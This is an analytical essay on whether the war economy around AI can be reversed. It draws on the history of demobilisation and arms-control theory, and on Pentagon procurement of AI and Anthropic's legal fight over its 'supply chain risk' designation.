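# Can the War Economy Around AI Be Reversed? The Record of Demobilisation, Arms Control and Nonproliferation

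## What a war economy is, and what reversing one would mean

A war economy is an economy, or one sector of it, in which military and security demand steers investment, law and politics. The phrase usually brings to mind a country at war, with car plants making tanks and ministries rationing steel. It also fits a peacetime arrangement in which a state buys weapons year after year, some firms depend on the orders, and officials and legislators treat both as normal. Since about 2015, and quickly since 2025, the leading AI companies, their investors and the armed forces of the United States and China have moved towards this arrangement through contracts, law and rivalry.

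Whether the war economy around AI can be reversed is only partly a new question, because states have demobilised after wars and signed treaties on battleships, missiles, and nuclear and biological weapons. But "reversal" can mean capping a military build-up, shrinking it, or converting its workers and facilities to civilian use, and a government that achieves one of these may never attempt the others.

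### Wartime mobilisation and the permanent kind

A full wartime mobilisation has a purpose and, at least in principle, an end. The American mobilisation of the 1940s was enormous and concentrated. According to the Independent Institute, one hundred firms took two-thirds of the war business and thirty-three took about half. General Motors alone had 8 per cent, but it had made cars before the war and went back to making them afterwards.

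Dwight D. Eisenhower's *Farewell Address* (1961), by contrast, described a permanent arms industry. The president, a former general, warned Americans about a "military-industrial complex". Until the Second World War, he said, "the United States had no armaments industry" (reprinted in Apple, 2026, *Eisenhower's Warning*), and makers of ploughs could make swords when the country needed them. The Cold War had changed this because the country could no longer risk improvising its defence in an emergency. Eisenhower did not propose to abolish the industry. Teaching American History's introduction to the *Farewell Address (1961)* adds that one can fault him for overlooking how much his own nuclear weapons policy had fed the complex.

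Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, studied the subject for some fifty years and made the phrase "permanent war economy" well known. He wrote in *Can taxpayers count on a "peace dividend"?* that in such an economy military activity is large and continuous, and people treat military output as an ordinary economic product. He traced the American version to NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950 in which the secretaries of state and defense argued from the experience of the Second World War that the country could arm heavily and live well at the same time.

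The idea is older than Melman. The Trotskyist writer T. N. Vance took it in 1951 from a 1944 article by Walter J. Oakes. After earlier wars, Vance wrote, businessmen led the return to peacetime goods and mostly resented any attempt to keep a larger army than before. Under a permanent war economy, war output becomes a legitimate end of economic activity. This seems to be the important difference for anyone hoping to reverse one. An armistice removes the justification for a wartime economy, but somebody has to decide to end one that continues in peacetime.

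Writers disagree about who directs a war economy. Melman (1974), in *How the Military Economy Works*, places the top directorate in government, above firms that keep the habits of private business. The political economist Shana Marshall (2026), in *A Violent Convergence*, a strongly critical policy paper, argues instead that private industry and finance hold influence over a weakened state. If Melman is right, a change of government policy could in principle achieve most of the reversal. On Marshall's account, the government would first have to recover its independence from its suppliers.

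### How a war economy becomes entrenched

Four mechanisms keep turning up in this literature. One of them works between states and the rest work mostly inside them.

The mechanism between states is the security dilemma. Many steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the British and German navies before 1914. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and block German trade, whatever Britain intended. Germany built its own fleet, which the British saw (correctly, Jervis says) as directed against them.

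Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three outcomes. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain gained. If Russia built alone, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain had wasted its money. So the balance favoured building. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

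Jervis argues that states reason this way because holding back while a rival arms is dangerous. The danger is lower for a country that is large or has defensible borders, so it can wait to see what the rival does. The dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Jervis adds that if a military-industrial complex makes a state value arms for their own sake, even states content with the status quo will find cooperation especially hard.

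That complex is an alliance of contractors, officials and legislators who would all lose something if the budget shrank. In the classic technique Marshall describes, contractors spread a weapon's production over as many political constituencies as possible, so that support for it survives even after it is obsolete. Retired officers who move into the defence industry link the military to its suppliers. Marshall adds venture capital investors as a newer member of the alliance. By her figures, at least $125 billion of venture capital went into military-technology start-ups between 2020 and 2024, compared with $43 billion in the previous four years. Investors who fund a start-up because they expect Pentagon orders have the same interest in those orders as the firm does, and are probably less willing to wait for them.

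The idea of the ratchet comes from Higgs. In an emergency, a government takes on new powers, agencies and spending. It gives up some of these afterwards, but not all, so the next emergency starts from a higher level. In the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs attributes this to opportunists inside and outside the state, who play a distinct part in each phase. Budgets show only some of the growth. His example in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* is the small, closely connected group who shaped American foreign and defence policy for decades after 1945, a legacy of the war that spending data would not reveal. Higgs distrusts government growth in general, and economists have other explanations for it, but his narrower claim that wartime institutions and habits of mind outlast the war does not depend on his politics.

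The last mechanism is that firms selling mainly to the military lose civilian skills and markets. They learn what one rich customer wants and get out of practice at selling cheap, reliable goods to the public. *In the Grip of a Permanent War Economy* (Melman, 2003) argues that the managers of the war economy also made Pentagon work far more lucrative than designing for civilian markets. The essay's budget figures are polemical and deserve less trust than its point about incentives. When the Cold War ended, Melman was asking why American factories, bases and laboratories were not converting to civilian work.

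The evidence is more mixed than Melman suggests. Marshall lists companies that serve both markets, among them General Electric, Honeywell and Samsung, so selling to an army does not by itself make a firm unable to serve other customers. But most of the movement she describes is from civilian to military work. In April 2026 she wrote that Volkswagen was in talks with the Israeli arms maker Rafael about using a German car plant to make missile components. When weapons firms expand into other fields, such as healthcare IT, they do so by exploiting their position as the government's largest contractors rather than by learning to compete for ordinary buyers.

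### Limits on weapons and limits on the industry

Arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament are easily confused terms for different kinds of agreement between states. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, and it may leave existing weapons in place. Nonproliferation means preventing a weapon or technology from spreading to states or groups that do not have it, though states that already have it may keep it. Disarmament means eliminating a class of weapons, including those already in arsenals.

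Governments have usually pursued several aims at once when negotiating arms treaties. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between disarming, making the rivalry more stable, and gaining an advantage by limiting the weapons in which the rival is ahead. Maurer interprets the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, as combining several of these aims. Signing a treaty is therefore poor evidence that a government wants a smaller military. Jon Wolfsthal's *Why Arms Control?* (2020) defends the nuclear agreements on the grounds that they set rules for a continuing competition and arguably stopped the race from getting worse.

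A treaty can therefore cap a weapon and leave the industry that makes it intact. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles, which counts as disarmament for that class. But a missile factory was going to go on making other missiles, so American negotiators devised a sensor for its gate that could tell whether a missile coming out was of the banned type.

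Reversal has three degrees that have to be kept apart: capping, shrinking and conversion. A cap stops a build-up from growing in some respect, but money can still flow to whatever the cap leaves out. Between the world wars, the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but went on arming in other ways. A build-up shrinks when budgets, forces and workforces fall. Conversion goes further by moving workers, factories, laboratories and firms to civilian production. Melman insisted that this transition had to be orderly and planned.

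A company can leave the arms business without converting any of its weapons production to civilian use. Texas Instruments, known for its calculators, used to make missiles and laser-guided bombs. In 1997 it sold that business to Raytheon, a company more focused on weapons. The sale made Texas Instruments a more civilian firm, but the capacity to make the bombs only changed owners.

### When states can agree on limits

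The world's militaries cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019). Two rivals who both arm often end up about where they began, so both should prefer an agreement that gives the same result for less money. Yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is insufficient, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing the other side to inspect, and they ask why states so often refuse inspections.

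Their answer is that inspection reveals too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman put this into a formal model with two states. One could arm in secret; the other watches, and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. In a "closed" deal the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open" deal the state under watch cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. A deal deters secret cheating only if

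δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in a given round with probability λ. Success is worth W, compared with the V a cheater gets once the deal has collapsed, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the arms race. The cheater loses S if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the effort fails and the monitor spots it, which happens with probability τ. Better monitoring raises τ and so increases the expected loss from cheating.

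This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would shift the balance of power sharply. But an open deal also has a maximum level, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the deal. If the minimum is below the maximum, some level of inspection suits both sides. Otherwise, no deal will work, however much goodwill the negotiators have. It follows that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because with perfect monitoring neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal.

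Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, building on work by Gregory Koblentz, explain this by Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and ran Saddam's personal protection, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also learn how he was protected. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where this was a risk. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

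The theory also fits the interwar years. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties did without inspectors, while talks on land and air forces failed because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how thin its defences were. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study make up about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of them the theory explains, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. They name three things that should ease the trade-off: a trusted third party that inspects and reports only on compliance, better remote sensing, and more open societies. Third-party inspection can be abused, however, as in Iraq, where American intelligence reportedly used the UN's inspectors for its own ends.

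In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine which technologies make the problem worst. Nearly everything an army uses has some civilian counterpart, so calling a technology "dual-use" (having both civilian and military uses) explains little. Vaynman and Volpe therefore divide the idea in two. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, judging by the technology's physical features, how developers build it, how states deploy it, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how deeply the technology runs through the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspectors must look harder when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more about the rest of the economy and armed forces when integration is high.

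They sorted twenty-four weapons technologies along these lines. Some changed category over time, which gave twenty-nine cases.

| Military use easy to tell apart? | Deeply integrated? | Examples | What states managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Limits, with a wide choice of ways to check them |
| No | No | Production of nuclear material, early biotechnology | Narrow bans or intrusive inspections |
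| Yes | Yes | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits that states checked by intelligence or restricted visits |
| No | Yes | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. The only treaty they find in that row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody could verify compliance.

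Satellites make the best test because their military and civilian uses became harder to separate over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and in 1967 the two powers banned nuclear arms in orbit without any provision for inspection. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. By then satellites also had so many military and commercial uses that the US government judged inspections an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed to produce an agreement.

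The two studies partly disagree about why an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964 but a similar negotiation, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles, which had been moved into hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that describes those physical differences at length. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is unclear from this episode which mattered more. The evidence for the easiest category is also limited to two cases, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, all else being equal.

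Other writers think this approach starts too late. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Alex Weisiger (2024) argues that one has to ask when adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could verify a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the notion that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. It also accuses Washington of trying to protect the process by keeping to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

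Coe and Vaynman have a reply to the point about hostile aims. If monitoring is good enough, a rival's intentions stop mattering, because the other side catches any cheating at once and responds. Their answer on Washington's conduct is weaker, because their model assumes that the wronged state always responds. If real governments ignore cheating to preserve the treaty, better inspection achieves much less than the inequality implies.

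Coe and Vaynman hold that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually so severe. On this view, contractors, legislators with factories in their districts, and agencies left over from the last emergency have little independent influence. That may be true of treaties, but it is much less plausible for budgets and factories, which a government can cut without inspections.

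The historical cases can help clarify this if we ask the same three questions of each. Did fear of a rival sustain the build-up, or did interests and habits at home? What reversed it, if anything did? And what did a treaty contribute? The last question is the hardest to answer, because a government that has run out of money or no longer faces an enemy may be glad to sign a treaty giving up weapons it was about to abandon anyway.

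## How AI companies became part of the American defence economy

The alliance between AI companies and the American military took about ten years to form, and the Pentagon made most of the early approaches. Silicon Valley had grown up on military semiconductor orders and research money, but from the 1990s its companies found a much bigger market among consumers and businesses. Meanwhile, the traditional arms contractors were merging after a 1993 dinner, known as the "Last Supper", at which Pentagon officials warned their executives of deep cuts. Relations with the technology firms worsened again in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had hacked them to spy on its citizens.

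The July 2026 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* investigation "The rise of the military-technology complex" traces how the two sides came back together. Much of it concerns purchasing rules, because these determined who could sell to the military and how quickly.

### A faster way to buy

In a lecture at Stanford University in April 2015, Ash Carter, Barack Obama's defence secretary, asked technology companies to work with the Pentagon again. He announced a new office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, less than four miles from Google's headquarters. The office was meant to sign contracts in months instead of years. Private companies were now the ones developing AI and automation, which Carter's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to use to offset the technological advances of China and Russia.

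The new office had little bargaining power. The Pentagon is the only buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers and had got used to dictating terms, but in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer", said Lauren Dailey, one of the unit's procurement specialists. Dailey turned to an obscure instrument called the "other transaction" agreement, which NASA first used in the 1950s during the space race. These agreements fall outside the standard contracting regulations and the law on competition for contracts. Everything in them is negotiable, including who owns the intellectual property.

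The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements traditionally paid only for research and prototypes. A start-up could build a successful prototype and then run out of money while it waited for an ordinary contract, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2016, Congress included an amendment of fewer than 150 words that allowed the Pentagon to move a successful prototype agreement straight into production.

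Dailey's unit built a routine around this. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and video demonstrations. Officials can choose several companies without a formal bidding process and pay each for a prototype. Because the pitching round counts as competition, they can later give a successful company a production deal without another round. Rejected competitors lose most of their chance to protest, and it is unclear how far they can contest an award in court.

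The Defense Department made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. The figures cover every technology the military buys this way, so AI accounts for only part of the growth. Follow-on production made up $2.2 billion of the 2024 total, or about an eighth. This suggests that the 2016 amendment has so far mattered mostly by raising expectations, since an investor can now back a start-up that has one small prototype agreement in the hope of years of steady orders.

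The faster route also has less oversight. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Obama, encouraged these agreements in some cases, but he also calls them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that officials did not know how many agreements they had, what they were worth or which had gone into production. Congress's auditors still found the data poor in September 2025. The public database of federal contracts leaves the agreements out, and the Pentagon does not publish the list it sends Congress each year. Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's defence secretary, nevertheless made them a preferred way of buying software in 2025. Congress would have to find out how much is spent through these agreements before it could cap the spending.

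Technology companies pushed for these changes and benefited from them. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded in 2003 with early money from the intelligence agencies' investment fund, sued the government in 2016 to win an army contract. It relied on a Clinton-era law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended other transaction agreements while chairing a Pentagon advisory board. He later drew criticism for urging more military spending on AI while investing in AI start-ups.

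But their complaint had some merit. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who now works for the weapons start-up Anduril, described soldiers using a dozen chat windows at once and copying information by hand from one machine to another.

### Project Maven and Google's exit

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to build AI into its intelligence work and operations. It began with computer vision software that recognised things in video, which the military used to monitor the Islamic State group. Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work and some resigned. Google did not renew its contract.

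Google's departure had little effect on Maven. Palantir, Anduril and Amazon's cloud business carried on with the work, as did Anthropic, a company founded in 2021 that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon has since deployed Palantir's version throughout the military to survey battlefields and recognise targets. Maven is now a "program of record", which means it has long-term funding and no longer has to be justified as an experiment. Texas Instruments' missile work similarly continued under a new owner after the company sold that business.

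In 2025 Google also dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. The company now says democracies need to lead in AI, language that Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026), a critical essay on private finance and the arms industry, treats as typical of the sector's change of position. Some of Google's staff still had objections, and in 2026 nearly 1,000 of them, with about a hundred from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed an open letter against letting the military use their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. But a protest inside one company puts less pressure on the Pentagon once several rivals can supply something similar.

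The Pentagon had plenty of suppliers by then. The government had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to leading AI companies for "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk's SpaceX and others signed agreements to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The terms are mostly secret. One signatory, the startup Reflection AI, has funding from an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner.

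These agreements also make limits on military AI harder to check, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that AI would fall into their "dead zone". A company's general-purpose models can now serve both office workers and military planners, and the planners use them on networks that foreign inspectors are unlikely to see.

### The money and the people

In the last fiscal year the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for work with nine AI companies selected by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The sum is well under 1 per cent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, although their contract ceilings are much higher. It is only a rough guide to military spending on AI, since it leaves out other companies and may include some of their work that has little to do with AI. Federal contracts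 specifically for AI rose in value from $355 million to $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2023, according to Phenomenal World, and nearly all of the increase came from the Defense Department.

The nine companies increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees also raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 per cent. The five big traditional contractors still spend far more on political influence. On this evidence, the AI companies have joined the alliance of contractors, officials and legislators as junior members.

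They are better represented inside the government. Marshall described retired officers joining contractors, but in the AI case many people have moved the other way:

- Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors.
- Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the army, came from Anduril.
- Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in defence start-ups, sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.
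- Four current or former executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir have taken the army's oath of office to advise it on technology.

Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. The prospect of military orders is also attracting companies from other fields. Sion Power, which made batteries for electric cars, announced that it would turn to making batteries for military drones, the reverse of the conversion from military to civilian production that Melman wanted.

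### Anthropic's refusal

Google chose to leave Maven, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon but on terms that the Pentagon would not accept. According to Anthropic's court filings, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth in February 2026, but they did not settle the matter (Kahn, 2026, *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its existence*).

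Anthropic said it would not give up its two exceptions because current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which would endanger soldiers and civilians, and because mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The company added that, as far as it knew, neither exception had affected a single government mission.

The government objected to any supplier having such a veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued on CNBC in November 2026 that companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons, so software they are barred from using for that work is a risk to the supply chain (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also complained of a ban on "battlefield management". The restrictions he described are broader than the two Anthropic says it kept, and the public statements do not resolve the difference.

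Hegseth announced in late February that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. His first announcement went much further than the law required. As Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out, Nvidia does business with the military and sells Anthropic essential chips. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced Nvidia to choose between the military and Anthropic.

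The formal notices of 4 March were narrower. Anthropic read them as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, not other dealings with the same customers.

Removing Claude took time. In mid-June, more than three months after the notices, Fortune (2026) reported that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites. So the Pentagon, too, had become somewhat dependent on its supplier, and it responded by signing up several competitors.

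Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two statutes. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a review by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the cases diverged. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under a defence procurement statute. She found that it did not meet the statute's requirements and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI.

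On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That was enough for the government to keep Claude banned from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

The dispute in Washington was about what counts as a risk. The statute covers a supplier that might "manipulate" its product. Anthropic argued that this requires a hostile purpose, but the majority held that it depends on what a company does, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could in theory change the model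 through updates, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to perform a task the department considered necessary. The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat the honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

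Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

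The Pentagon is right to worry about reliability, because an army cannot base its plans on software that may refuse an order, and a subcontractor's software can fail it as badly as its own. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon was able to do. The designation adds a penalty by stopping other companies from using Claude in their defence work. If the September ruling stands, a company considering whether to refuse a military use must expect to lose its sales to those companies for defence work as well as its own contracts.

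The dispute does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Quartz reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the months after the standoff began. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock-market flotation on record. The company estimates that it has lost billions of dollars of business, but no court has tested that estimate, and it is hard to say how fast the company would have grown without the dispute.

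### How much the companies depend on defence

The Pentagon accounted for only a small share of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, which makes the label "war economy" harder to apply to the company. This share is unusually clear because Anthropic's executives had to tell a court what the company stood to lose. They expected to lose immediately more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. At about the same time, the company's total revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Both figures are annual rates, and together they put the Pentagon's share at about 0.8 per cent.

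The true dependence was somewhat higher, because the $150 million does not include potential losses from defence contractors and others that rely on the department. The executives thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from these customers. Annualised public-sector revenue had also quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Even so, no single customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

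Lockheed Martin is at the other extreme. It is one of five companies that together receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations, and the Pentagon is the only American buyer for much of what it makes. Without military work, it would be a different company. Palantir is between the two. It sells to businesses as well as governments, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits a surge in military work with making it profitable in 2022, and its revenue from defence contracts has grown by an average of 50 per cent a year over the past decade. Losing the Pentagon's business would seriously harm Palantir, whereas Anthropic floated on the stock market while the Pentagon was excluding it.

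Private capital makes the military's share look smaller still.

| Money | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing and expected defence contracts, per year | over $0.15 billion | The Standard |
| Pentagon money earmarked for nine AI companies, last fiscal year | over $5.8 billion | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| All "other transaction" agreements, 2024 | $18 billion | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
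| Venture capital for defence technology, 2025 | $49 billion | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| Anthropic's flotation, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Adevărul |

Anthropic raised more than four times as much in one share sale as the Pentagon committed through all its other transaction agreements in 2024. It had already raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

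One can read these numbers in two ways. On the first reading, the leading AI laboratories are civilian companies with a military sideline that they could drop at little cost. Most would have no factories to convert and few workers to retrain. The war economy around AI would then consist mainly of firms such as Anduril and Palantir and their investors.

The second reading is that security demand now shapes the rules under which every AI company operates, regardless of how much of their revenue it provides. The definition of a war economy covers law and politics as well as investment, and there is a good deal of legal and political evidence for this reading. Congress and the Pentagon rewrote purchasing rules to suit technology companies. Washington controls the export of advanced chips on security grounds. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, already shut out of Pentagon work, was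 sending senior staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its own technology. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company that refuses military contracts may still face this kind of pressure.

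Security arguments also help companies resist regulation. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that leading AI companies have presented too much regulation as a danger to national security. Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government thirty days to review new models before release, but only after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former chief AI adviser, had adjusted it. Industries commonly lobby against regulation without any war economy, so this is weaker evidence than the export controls. Still, it suggests that a company with almost no defence income may have reason to keep talking about military rivalry.

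The second reading seems more accurate about law, and the first about money. This matters for reversal because cancelling the Pentagon's AI contracts would barely affect the finances of a company like Anthropic, and it would not repeal the export controls or end the rivalry that justifies them.

### If private investment fell

The AI companies' financial independence depends on private money that may not last. Phenomenal World argues that they already treat military work as a hedge, because contracts, subsidies and diplomatic backing would protect them if commercial AI proved unprofitable. The essay cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. That evidence is already dated. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and Mint reports that the company made a small operating profit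 in the second quarter. But OpenAI's losses were deepening in the same period, so the motive to hedge probably varies considerably between companies.

A fall in investment would hurt AI companies because they have promised to spend so much. Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Anthropic can leave some of these contracts early, but under others it must pay even if it doesn't use the machines. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the cloud agreements alone at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of that spending.

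Spread evenly, that is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it went public, so it could survive a bad year or two, but after that it would need customers with large budgets.

The Pentagon could not fill such a gap with its present AI contracts. This one company's cloud bill is at least two and a half times the value of all "other transaction agreements" in 2024, and paying it would take about 5 or 6 per cent of the defence budget. Congress and the president would have to approve a rescue on that scale, as they would a major weapons programme. Without a rescue, a fall in private investment would shrink the build-up. Laboratories would train fewer large models, and many defence start-ups would fail. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies the industry, expects many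 of these start-ups to fail in any case.

But the companies that survived would probably depend more on the military than before, because their commercial revenue and private funding would have fallen and the Pentagon would be one of the few customers still able to place large orders. A laboratory in that position could no longer afford a refusal like Anthropic's. Whether the government would pay to keep the laboratories going depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks falling behind China would be.

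## How rivalry between the United States and China sustains the build-up

American officials who want more military AI usually cite China as the reason. If they are right that China is arming, even a government that resisted pressure from its contractors would have a motive to keep building. This is a security dilemma, and it gets worse when neither side can see what the other is doing. Chinese analysts can learn a great deal about American military AI from court filings, lobbying records and share prospectuses, but American analysts have much less to read about China's.

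### What outsiders know about China's military AI

The Chinese government states its aims openly. In 2015 Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy, to get private companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and suppliers. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, applied the policy to AI in a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for AI throughout the economy and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips. It also told the armed forces to speed up the adoption of "intelligentised" systems, its word for military AI.

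These documents are good evidence of intentions, but they reveal little about purchases. The People's Liberation Army publishes some of its tenders but not the classified ones. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable total to compare with the $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked for nine AI companies. It is also hard to tell how much choice Chinese companies have. No refusal like Google's or Anthropic's seems to have become public in China, which could mean that the laboratories are willing or that they are not free to object.

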